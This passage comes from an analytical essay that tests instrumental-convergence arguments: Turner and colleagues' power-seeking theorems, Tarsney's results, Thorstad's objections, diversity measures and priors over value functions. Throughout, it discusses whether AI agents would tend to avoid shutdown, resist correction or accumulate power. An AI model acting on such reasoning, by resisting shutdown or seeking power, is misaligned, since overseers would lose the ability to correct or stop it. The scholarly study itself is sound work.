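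We can test this in a much smaller version that keeps the number of actions the same. The world is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent cares only about where it ends. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent can raise or lower the number by 0.01 or leave it alone. It can instead use the first step to improve its technology, and then raise or lower the number by 0.1, or leave it alone, at each of the remaining 999 steps.

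Without technology, the number can end at any of 2,001 values between −10 and 10. With technology, it can end at any of 1,999 values between −99.9 and 99.9. The agent therefore has two fewer possible results with technology, but their range is about ten times as wide.

| How far apart two numbers must be for their values to be largely unrelated | What the agent does first |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.01 (independence) | Strictly prefers technology 47.3% of the time, prefers to do without it 47.4%, indifferent 5.3% |
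| About 1 | Improves its technology about 90% of the time |
| Much more than 200 | Almost always improves its technology |

The first line follows from counting the 3,799 possible end points, each of which is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Of these, 1,798 require technology, 1,800 are possible only without it, and 201 are possible either way.

In the second line, the value function has many peaks, and the highest is about equally likely to be anywhere in the wider range. The agent can reach only a tenth of that range without technology. In the third line, the value function is nearly straight over the whole range, so the agent wants the number to be as high or as low as possible. Technology is then worthwhile with as few as two steps, because one change of 0.1 moves the number further than two changes of 0.01.

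The advantage grows as the world contains more numbers. If technology makes the reachable region about ten times as wide in each direction, the region that the agent can reach without it is about a hundredth of the whole in a world of two numbers, and about a thousandth in a world of three. If an agent could move all 1,000 of Gillen's numbers much further than the distance over which its values change, it would almost never find its favourite result within the smaller region.

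Gillen's conclusion holds in this model even though technology gives the agent no more actions and slightly fewer possible results. But it depends on the agent's favourite result being far from the present state of the world. An agent that wants the number to stay at 0 has no use for technology, and one that wants it to be exactly 0.03 needs the smaller steps. Such agents are rare under a Gaussian process of this kind because the present state has no special status in it. If training or design tends to produce agents that are content with something close to the present state, the wider range is less useful to them.

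### Counting options and measuring variety

Economists have argued about number and variety when trying to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu 2016, first printed in 1990) showed that counting the options is the only way to rank such sets that satisfies three plausible axioms. The first is that all single-option sets give the same freedom, since they give no choice. The second is that having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which gives more freedom.

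Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a naive principle, and the bus example gives a reason to doubt their third axiom. A blue bus alone gives as much freedom as a car alone. If a red bus is added to each, the axiom implies that a choice between two buses gives as much freedom as a choice between a bus and a car. Most people would disagree, because the red bus duplicates what the first set already had. The axiom leaves out how the new option is related to the old ones, just as independence does for values.

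In 2000 the same two economists proposed counting groups of similar options. As Nehring and Puppe explain in *Diversity*, we divide a set into as few groups as possible, with all the members of each group similar to one another, and count the groups. A hundred arrangements of paperclips and a heap of staples then count as two. But this method allows no degrees of similarity. A 20 mm clip might count as similar to a 29 mm clip but not to a 31 mm clip, although the two longer clips are almost the same.

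Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, used distances instead. In his simplest formula, a new option adds as much diversity as its distance from the nearest option already in the set, so a near copy adds almost nothing. But the total can depend on the order in which we add the options. If we start with a 20 mm clip, adding a 30 mm clip and then a 40 mm one contributes 10 + 10 = 20, while adding the 40 mm clip first contributes 20 + 10 = 30. Weitzman showed that the formula gives the same total in every order only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. This holds for species on an evolutionary tree but not for lengths.

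*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe 2002) gives each attribute a weight and defines the diversity of a set as the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. Whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so "mammal" counts only once in a set containing both. Near copies add little because they have few attributes that the rest of the set lacks. When the options lie along a line and every relevant attribute covers an unbroken stretch of it, the diversity is the value of the first option plus the distances between neighbours. For our three clips, those distances add up to 20. If distance is the difference in length, clips of intermediate lengths add nothing, so only the range matters, much as it does for an agent that wants a number to be as high or as low as possible.

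These measures are relevant to agents because Nehring and Puppe's framework can also describe the value of keeping options open. Suppose an agent wants something with one particular attribute, but we don't know which. If each attribute's weight is the probability that the agent wants it, a set's diversity is the probability that it contains something the agent wants. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the agent wants a bus of any colour and a 50% chance that it wants a car, a set of two buses scores 0.5 and a set of one bus and one car scores 1.

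Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, had studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. In his theory a set is always at least as good as any part of it, and a person may strictly prefer a menu with fish and meat to a menu with either alone. This makes sense for a diner who doesn't yet know what they will feel like eating. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory, and in their version too the person acts as if they had beliefs about their possible future preferences. The value of a set S then has the form

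value of S = Σ π(s) · max over x in S of U(x, s),

where π(s) is the probability of ending up with preferences s, and U(x, s) is how good option x would then be.

The average value of a set of options to an agent with random desires has the same form, except that the uncertainty is ours about the agent rather than the diner's about dinner. But the agent itself usually knows what it wants, so a set can be valuable on average and still give a particular agent no reason to pursue it, as with the third of agents who already had their favourite row of paperclips. A high average value therefore isn't enough to support a counting argument about what most agents would do.

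Kreps's condition also assumes that an option is equally good whichever set we choose it from, which is the same assumption as valuing the two rows of paperclips equally. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gives some ordinary reasons to doubt it. A longer menu takes more time to think about, and having more options than other people can cause resentment and damage relationships. Dekel and colleagues allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves to a smaller set.

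Measures based on distance have a further limit, which Gaussian processes share if correlation depends only on distance. Suppose we describe outcomes by four yes-or-no properties, and measure distance by how many properties differ. Nehring and Puppe compare the set {0000, 0011, 1010, 0110} with the set {0000, 0011, 1010, 1001}. In each set, every outcome differs from every other in exactly two properties, so under such a Gaussian process the value of the best outcome has the same distribution in both sets. But no outcome in the second set has the second property. Suppose an agent wants one of the four properties to be present or absent, and each of those eight goals is equally likely. Some outcome in the first set always meets the goal, but no outcome in the second set does when the agent wants the second property to be present, which happens one time in eight.

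## Power-seeking theorems that swap values between outcomes

We can start with a single value function and ask what the agent would do if its values were swapped between outcomes, instead of choosing a probability distribution over value functions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to prove that in many environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. The environments are Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and the effect of an action depends only on the present state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

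### Counting the versions of one value function

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent controlling him values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. These three numbers can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and the resulting value functions make up the orbit of the original one.

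| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six versions favour staying alive. We can prove that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers by pairing the versions. In any version where death has the highest value, we can swap the values of death and the cherry. The cherry then has the highest value, so the agent goes right. Repeating the swap restores the original, so two different versions that favour death can't lead to the same version that favours the cherry. At least as many versions therefore favour going right as going left. Swapping death with the apple instead gives a separate set of versions that favour going right, so at least twice as many versions favour going right as going left. With n kinds of fruit, at least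 n times as many would.

The argument works for any three numbers, as long as we count only strict preferences when there are ties. It also works for an agent that ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers, because only the top-ranked outcome matters.

To turn the count into a probability, we need permutation invariance, the assumption that every version in an orbit is equally likely. Under this assumption, if the three values always differ, the agent goes right with probability two-thirds, whatever else we believe about its values.

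When chance affects the results, an option can offer more choices than another and still be worse under most ways of assigning values to outcomes. Suppose an agent can have X for certain, or choose between two lotteries, one giving Y with probability 0.7 and Z with probability 0.3, and the other reversing those probabilities. If the values are 1, 0.5 and 0, a lottery is best in four of the six ways to assign them to X, Y and Z. If they are 1, 0.8 and 0, X is best in four of the six, because when X is worth 0.8, the better lottery is worth only 0.7. Turner and colleagues therefore require the larger option to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that some way of swapping outcomes turns everything the agent could achieve with the smaller option into something it could achieve with the larger. No swap turns a certain outcome into a lottery, so their theorems don't apply to this example.

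Turner and colleagues mainly apply the theorems to shutdown, which they represent as a state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward looks for the best state, or cycle of states, to end up in. When there are many states it could stay in, shutdown is the best one in only a small share of the versions of the reward function. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid being switched off. They add that an agent may still pass through a state that it wouldn't stay in.

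Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conclusion doesn't show that an agent would try to disempower humanity, which is what an argument about catastrophe needs to show. An agent that resists shutdown might not want to disempower humanity, although its resistance would make it harder to stop if it did. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Thorstad also points out that their definition of power, an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, fits an agent that wants to save the whales.

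Even when a move leads to more power in this sense, most agents may not choose it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, only a third of agents make the move that leads to more power, because it is a detour for the others.

### Decision rules that we can retarget

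Turner and Tadepalli show that such theorems can hold even when the agent doesn't maximise anything. They consider any rule that takes a setting, such as a value function, and gives a probability to each result. A rule is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement turns every setting where the rule favours A into one where it favours B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, each orbit contains at least n times as many settings where the rule favours B as settings where it favours A.

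A rule that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random trivially meets the condition, because it favours survival whatever values we give the endings. A rule that always heads for the ghost doesn't meet it, because no change to those values would make the rule favour survival.

The rule can also be a training process, which takes a reward function and produces a trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli caution that the trained agent may not have the reward as its goal, but they expect different rewards to produce agents that do different things. They speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. In their example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so it stays there even if the reward changes. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, can learn to pursue many different results.

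The theorem requires every value function produced by a swap to be one we allow. If we rule out functions that give similar outcomes very different values, many of the swaps violate this requirement.

### Why every pair has the same correlation

Permutation invariance lets us swap any pair of outcomes for any other, so the values of every pair have the same correlation, however similar the outcomes are. Tarsney assumes permutation invariance but not independence, so he allows values to be correlated, but only to the same degree for every pair.

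Correlations between the values don't change how likely the agent is to make any given choice if the values have a joint normal distribution and a common correlation ρ that is at least 0 and less than 1. In this case, we can split each value into a shared part and an independent part, as we did for the arrangements of paperclips. The shared part adds the same amount to every outcome, so it cancels out when the agent compares two acts.

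Few of the versions in an orbit are orderly. Suppose, for example, that four outcomes lie along a line and an agent gives them the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. If the values of neighbouring outcomes may differ by at most 1, only 0, 1, 2, 3 and its reverse are possible, which is 2 of the 24 arrangements. With ten outcomes and the values 0 to 9, it is 2 of 3,628,800. Permutation invariance gives each arrangement the same probability, so an orderly value function is already extremely unlikely with ten outcomes.

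Now suppose that stopping gives the agent the outcome at the left-hand end, while gaining resources lets it choose any of the other three. The agent prefers to gain resources in 18 of the 24 arrangements, a ratio of 3:1. If only the two orderly arrangements are possible, it prefers to stop in one and to gain resources in the other, so the ratio falls to 1:1. The theorem's basic claim, that at least as many arrangements favour the larger option as the smaller one, still holds.

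Similarity can also reverse the result. Suppose an agent must choose between two workshops. In one it can make a heap of staples or clear a field, and in the other it can make any of three arrangements of paperclips. The staples, the field and the paperclips have unrelated values, but the three arrangements may resemble one another. The probabilities below assume normally distributed values.

| Correlation between the arrangements | Prefers the workshop with three arrangements | Prefers the workshop with two unlike results |
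|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 59% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |

The workshop with three results contains a copy of the workshop with two, since we can swap the staples with one arrangement and the field with another. Under permutation invariance, the agent therefore prefers the larger set of results 60 per cent of the time. If the values of similar results have a correlation of 0.9, it usually prefers the smaller set.

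Thorstad's Dreamland example depends on the same point. He imagines that designers give an agent the option of entering Dreamland, a large network of states that it can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal.

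Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. If they accept the conclusion, designers have an easy way to make the agent harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the states are and value them similarly, they give up the kind of counting that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the claim that the agent would value the states similarly.

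He is right that we then can't learn much from the number of states, but we can still count outcomes that differ substantially. Suppose all of Dreamland's states have the same value, and the agent could instead have any of four outcomes that are unrelated to Dreamland and to one another. If the five values are independent draws from the same distribution, one agent in five prefers Dreamland, however many states it contains. The same is true if we replace Dreamland with a single shutdown state. So an argument that agents will usually avoid shutdown can still work despite the objection, but it needs several alternatives that differ substantially from shutdown and from one another, and a measure of distance to show that they do.

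### Swaps that preserve distances

Some of the swaps in these theorems are harmless even if similar outcomes have similar values. Suppose the values have a joint normal distribution, every outcome's value has the same mean and variance, and the correlation between two outcomes' values depends only on the distance between the outcomes. Let A be the set of outcomes that one act makes available, and B the set that another makes available. B contains a copy of A, called A′.

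1. Suppose that swapping each outcome in A with its counterpart in A′ leaves the distances among all these outcomes unchanged.
2. The swap then leaves all the correlations among their values unchanged too.
3. So the best outcome in A beats the best in A′ exactly as often as the reverse.
4. The other outcomes in B can only improve the best that B has to offer.
5. So the agent is at least as likely to prefer B.

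The workshops fail at step 1 because the swap exchanges the staples and the field, which are far apart, for two arrangements of paperclips that are close together.

A version of Turner and colleagues' example of a robot that can move around three similar rooms passes the test. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a corridor with two rooms. We can swap each position in the single room with the matching position in one of the corridor rooms. Positions a metre apart stay a metre apart, so the robot is at least as likely to choose the corridor as the single room. If all three rooms are equally unlike one another, it chooses the corridor with probability two-thirds. If the two corridor rooms resemble each other more than either resembles the single room, the probability is between a half and two-thirds, because the corridor rooms tend to receive similar values and the second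 one adds less to the chance that the best room is there.

Another way to preserve similarity is to swap the weights an agent gives to different features. Turner and Tadepalli start with an agent that judges outcomes by what Montezuma's Revenge shows on the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because the player can then have more combinations of points, items and surroundings. If any screen can have any value, leaving is therefore best under nearly every assignment of values to screens.

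They then consider agents that care only about the keys, swords, torches and amulets on the final screen, with each kind of item adding a fixed amount of value. Such a value function has four weights instead of a separate number for every screen. If we swap the weights, two screens with the same items still have equal value.

In Turner and Tadepalli's example, an agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. If it explores three more rooms, it can also finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. They assume that every item has a different positive weight. If the trained agent stays, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, so swapping these two weights gives a version that leaves. So at least as many versions leave as stay, which is a much weaker result than counting screens gives.

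An agent that could reliably get both items would leave in every version, because a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone. But this follows from the assumption that every item is worth having, without any swapping.

### Value functions over whole histories

The theorems also depend on what we let the agent care about. Suppose an agent presses one of two keys, left or right, at each of ten steps. If it presses left first, its screen goes blank and stays blank whatever it presses later. If it presses right first, each of the 512 possible sequences of later presses produces a different series of pictures.

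If the machine cares only about what appears on the screen, there are 513 outcomes, and only one is a blank screen. When all the values differ, the machine prefers to press the right key first in exactly 512 of every 513 versions. Pressing the left key is like shutdown because it ends the machine's influence over anything it cares about.

But suppose the machine can also care about which keys it presses. There are now 512 histories that begin with the left key and 512 that begin with the right. Swapping each history with a counterpart on the other side turns every version that favours the left key into one that favours the right, and vice versa. The odds are therefore even, and the tendency to keep the screen working disappears. The same happens in any environment where equal numbers of histories follow each first action, if each history has a definite result and the agent may value its own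 actions in any way.

The large majority in the 513-outcome example therefore came from assuming that all the histories with a blank screen have the same value. This is an assumption about similarity, even though it looks like a choice of how to describe the outcomes.

We can predict the machine's first move even if the values of the 512 blank-screen histories are only similar, not equal. Suppose these values have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, because the histories differ only in which keys the machine pressed. If the other 512 values are independent and all the values are normally distributed, the machine presses the right key first about 98 per cent of the time. So our ability to predict that move depends almost entirely on whether the machine values the blank-screen histories similarly.

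### What Tarsney's results need

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about values and allows any finite tree of decisions and chance events. He compares two positions by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each. His random agent maximises expected utility, chooses at random when options tie, and has a value function drawn from a distribution with three properties.

1. Symmetry, which is permutation invariance.
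2. Regularity: no region of possible value functions has zero probability, if the region has any volume.
3. Non-uniformity: the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

He offers four ways in which one position can confer more power than another, and they need different assumptions.

| The more powerful position's lotteries | A random agent's choice | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
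| Include all the other position's lotteries, and more (inclusion) | More likely to choose it than not | Regularity |
| Have all the other position's lotteries in their interior (interiority) | Almost certain to choose it | Non-uniformity |
| Include a swapped copy of the other position's lotteries, and more (permuted inclusion) | At least as likely to choose it as not | Symmetry |
| Have a swapped copy of the other position's lotteries in their interior (permuted interiority) | More likely to choose it than not | All three |

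Interiority means that the agent can shift probability in every direction from its old lotteries. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes, each with a probability of one third, and in a new position it could move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it values all three outcomes equally, it prefers the new position, because there it can move probability from the worst outcome to the best. This holds for every value function that isn't uniform, so it doesn't matter whether similar outcomes have similar values.

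Tarsney adds that the agent would take some risk to reach such a position. If its present position is worth 0.60, the new one 0.61 and failure 0.10, it will accept a probability of failure of up to almost 2 per cent.

Inclusion gives the agent extra lotteries without taking any away, so the agent can't be worse off, but it is better off only if it strictly prefers one of the extra lotteries. Regularity guarantees that some agents do. A regular distribution can still make the values of close outcomes strongly correlated, so the result still holds under that kind of similarity. A strict Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast values can change with distance, is incompatible with regularity because it rules out every value function that changes faster. Without regularity, the extra lotteries may not make any agent better off. For example, if an agent can already choose a 20 mm or a 40 mm paperclip,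 and the value it assigns must rise or fall steadily with length, then adding a 30 mm clip never makes it better off.

Tarsney thinks inclusion captures part of the case for gathering information. If information is free, an agent can ignore it and act as it would have without it, so every lottery it could already choose remains available. He grants that this is somewhat idealised, and that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off some possibilities.

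Neither condition ever holds in a grand-world decision. If each outcome records whether the agent gained power, then no outcome is possible both after gaining power and without gaining it. For example, an agent with great wealth can't bring about a future in which it never sought wealth. Permuted interiority also fails, because it requires the agent to be able to adjust the probability of every outcome in the model, so only permuted inclusion is left.

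Permuted inclusion doesn't always make an agent strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. In Tarsney's example, going up gives an agent a single lottery over three outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down confers more power. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second and down whenever it prefers the second to the first, so it is equally likely to go either way.

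This particular obstacle does not arise in a grand-world decision. Because the two positions share no outcomes, regularity ensures that the extra lotteries sometimes change which position an agent chooses, so a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the position with more power.

This still relies on symmetry, which we have to give up if similar outcomes have similar values. But we can make the same argument with a swap that preserves distances. We swap each future in which the agent didn't gain power with the otherwise similar future in which it did. If two futures without power are close, their counterparts with power will usually be equally close, so the swap preserves the relevant distances. If the values have the same mean and variance and a joint normal distribution, the agent is then at least as likely to gain power as not. In the example of the two rows of paperclips, where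 the agent could stop or gain resources first, this means that at most half of agents strictly prefer to stop. The actual share, as we saw, is between 17 and 25 per cent when the values differ.

The swap also assumes that agents are as likely to value the process of gaining power as to object to it. Tarsney considers agents with such attitudes and finds it natural, given our ignorance, to treat aversion and attraction as equally likely. He accepts that nothing could then be almost certain to appeal to every agent, since some might have a very strong aversion to it.

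### Positions that power doesn't rank

Many pairs of positions satisfy none of Tarsney's four relations. He also proves that no complete ranking could always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of control. For example, with four outcomes, the agent in one position can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of one third. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the others with one sixth each.

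| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Permutation invariance lets us expect almost all agents to be easy to please, or almost all to be hard to please. Tarsney makes these distributions very slightly less extreme to satisfy regularity, but that doesn't affect the result. So even if we are certain that no outcome is special, we can't say which position is more attractive without knowing how the agent's values are spread.

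The workshops give another reason we can't rank positions by power alone. We knew how the value of each outcome was distributed in that case, but we also needed to know which outcomes were similar.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position than this, because absolute power makes every lottery available. The argument relies on inclusion, so it doesn't require symmetry. Tarsney concedes that absolute power may be impossible if we describe outcomes finely enough. But expected utility changes continuously with the lotteries available, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty should be nearly as attractive.

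If an agent can get close to its favourite outcome but can't reach it exactly, the attraction depends on similarity. Suppose its values run from 0 to 1 and obey a Lipschitz bound of L, and it has a probability of 1 − q of getting within a distance d of its favourite. Its expected utility is then at least

(1 − q)(1 − L · d),

provided that L · d is no more than 1. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, a 98 per cent chance of a paperclip within a millimetre of the ideal length is worth at least 0.93. But for an agent that wants one particular six-digit number on a screen, a number that is off by one digit is worth nothing. Near-absolute power appeals to that agent only if it can get the exact number.

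Tarsney notes that agents may still decline near-absolute power if they have very good prospects without it, or if seeking it has serious drawbacks. He also doubts that we could learn much from his results about agents in a world like ours, where many parties hold power and nobody can expect to control everything.

### Whether the agent could easily have had swapped values

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting the versions in an orbit gives them equal weight, although some may be more likely than others in practice. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner draws the stronger conclusion that, since most goals conflict with ours, "the agent would very probably resist correction".

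Thorstad thinks this step needs more support. An agent acts on the values it has, so swapped versions of them are relevant only if the agent could easily have had one of them instead. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four outcomes, 18 give one of the crimes the highest value. Thorstad doesn't conclude that he was lucky to turn out as he did, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

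The example shows that equal weights are wrong for a person whose upbringing we know something about, but not which weights are right for an artificial agent. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent with even imperfect training and a moderate ability to learn values would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so it can't confirm or refute this prediction.

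Retargetability extends the argument to training, because the swaps then apply to the reward that designers choose. If a method can train an agent to do many different things, a different reward could have produced an agent that seeks power. But we also need to know how likely designers are to choose such a reward, or to produce such an agent by mistake with a different one. Counting the rewards in an orbit doesn't give us either probability.

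## Which distribution over value functions to use

We could decide how likely each value function is by using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. This works well for dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that people design dice to land on each face equally often, so dice are no evidence for a general rule about ignorance. The probabilities also depend on which possibilities we list. If we treated every orientation of a die in space as equally likely, we would expect dice to often come to rest balanced on a corner, which almost never happens.

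### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a famous example of this problem. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How we draw the chord | When it is longer than the side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
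| Join two random points on the circle | The second point falls on the third of the circle farthest from the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius, and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius | The point lies in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | The midpoint lies in a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

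Each method spreads probability evenly over something, but "at random" doesn't specify which method to use. Critics of counting arguments think "a random value function" is underspecified in the same way. We saw a small example of this earlier, when the agent became less likely to choose staples if we drew the square root of a value evenly instead of the value itself.

We could settle our disagreement about the method of drawing chords by watching someone draw ten thousand of them. If about 3,300 were long, almost everyone would accept that the probability of a long chord was one third. We can't settle which distribution over value functions to use in this way, because nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent machines.

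Defenders of counting arguments can accept that no distribution is uniquely correct. They reply that nearly every reasonable distribution gives only a tiny share to goals that would be good for humans, because making such goals likely would require building a lot of specific information about humans into the distribution. The choice among reasonable distributions would then matter less than it does in Bertrand's paradox, where the three answers differ enough to affect a bet. We should be alarmed whether a distribution puts the share of good goals at one in a billion or one in a trillion.

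The critics reply that "nearly every reasonable distribution" is itself a counting claim, which needs its own measure over distributions. They add that a process can easily produce outcomes that are rare among the possibilities. For example, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a minute fraction would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

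I think this answer works against anyone who infers a small probability directly from a small share. But people who expect friendly goals still have to explain where the specific information comes from. Suppose a goal's share is one in a million. If each training example eliminated half of the remaining rivals, about 20 examples would make that goal as likely as not. Training uses far more than 20 examples, but an example eliminates a rival goal only if that goal would make the agent behave differently, and much of the dispute about training is over whether rival goals would do that.

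### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who worked on a logic of evidence in the 1940s and 1950s, compared two ways of treating possibilities as equally likely. Suppose an agent either likes or dislikes each of three outcomes. There are eight complete descriptions, which specify the agent's attitude to each outcome, and four structures, which specify only how many outcomes the agent likes. We can give equal weight to each complete description, or give equal weight to each structure and divide that weight equally among the descriptions that fit it.

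| Outcomes the agent likes | Complete descriptions | Weight of each, if descriptions are equal | Weight of each, if structures are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The two measures differ greatly in what they let us learn. Suppose there are eleven outcomes and we find that the agent likes the first ten. Two complete descriptions fit this evidence, one in which it likes the eleventh and one in which it doesn't. If all descriptions have equal weight, the chance that it likes the eleventh is still 1/2.

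If the twelve structures have equal weight, each gets 1/12. Only one description has the agent liking all eleven outcomes, so it gets the whole 1/12. Eleven descriptions have the agent liking exactly ten outcomes, and they share 1/12 equally, so the one in which it dislikes only the last outcome gets 1/132. An agent that likes the first ten outcomes is therefore eleven times as likely to like the eleventh as to dislike it, which gives a chance of 11/12 that it likes the eleventh.

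Carnap rejected equal weights on complete descriptions because they make it impossible to learn from experience. For value functions, equal weights make the values of different outcomes independent of each other, which Gallow also assumes. Even if we knew that an agent liked a billion rows of paperclips, we would have to think it as likely to dislike the next one as to like it.

Independence also makes us very confident about how many outcomes the agent likes, although we are supposed to know nothing about this. With 1,000 outcomes, it implies a probability of more than 99 per cent that the agent likes between 450 and 550 of them. If the structures have equal weight, the probability is about 10 per cent.

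Carnap's second measure lets us learn from experience, but it ignores similarity. It is permutation-invariant, so every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, one third. If the agent likes ten rows of paperclips, the chance that it likes the next outcome is 11/12, whether that outcome is another row or an empty universe. Carnap later tried to let evidence count for more in similar cases, which requires a measure of distance.

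### Counting functions, programs and parameters

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ value functions that assign one of two values to each of 1,000 outcomes. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of at most 100 bits, and each computes at most one function, so fewer than 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹ of these value functions can be written in 100 bits. If we give every function the same weight, we should be practically certain that the agent's values follow no rule that short.

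We could count programs instead. Suppose we toss a coin for each bit of a program until the program is complete, and then see which function it computes. We get any particular 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A function that a 100-bit program computes is therefore at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as when we counted functions. Researchers call this kind of distribution a simplicity prior.

A simplicity prior depends on the programming language. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) points out that we can make a given function's probability as large or small as we like by choosing the language. In a language where the bit 0 means "maximise paperclips", that goal has a probability of one half. Translating programs from one language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but a translation that adds 200 bits can change a probability by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

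In most ordinary languages, short programs use few features of an outcome. In our earlier example of an agent that cares about three of 20 yes-or-no properties, picking out the three takes about 13 bits, and listing a verdict for each of their eight combinations takes another 8. Listing a verdict for every combination of all 20 properties takes 1,048,576 bits. If an agent uses three properties and coin tosses set its eight verdicts, two outcomes that differ in one randomly chosen property get the same verdict 92.5 per cent of the time.

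But some short programs ignore similarity, such as the earlier rule about an even number of thousandths of a millimetre, or a rule that approves of exactly those worlds with an even number of atoms. So under a simplicity prior, we should expect similar outcomes to usually get similar values only if rules like these have a small share of the weight.

A third possibility is to draw a neural network's weights at random and see which functions result. Weights, also called parameters, are the large set of numbers on which the network's behaviour depends. Most AI systems today are neural networks, and developers start with random weights and adjust them through training.

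A single artificial neuron is small enough for us to do this exactly. Suppose its inputs are two properties of an outcome, x and y, each either +1 or −1, and it classifies the outcome as good if ax + by + c is greater than 0 and as bad otherwise. There are four possible outcomes, so there are 16 ways to classify them. We calculated how often each way occurs if a, b and c come from the same bell curve centred on 0.

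| Verdicts | Number of such functions | Chance of each, counting functions | Chance of each, drawing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all four outcomes | 2 | 6.25% | 10.8% |
| Depend on one property | 4 | 6.25% | 10.8% |
| One outcome differs from the other three | 8 | 6.25% | 4.4% |
| Depend on whether x and y match (parity) | 2 | 6.25% | 0% |

The rules that use at most one property are more than twice as likely as those in the third row, even though we put no preference for simple rules into this calculation. Similar outcomes also tend to get the same verdict. Two outcomes get the same verdict 61 per cent of the time if they differ in one property and 39 per cent of the time if they differ in both. If we count functions instead, both figures are 50 per cent.

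A single neuron cannot compute parity with any choice of weights. Larger networks can, so we need experiments to find out how likely they are to do so.

### The argument that networks should overfit

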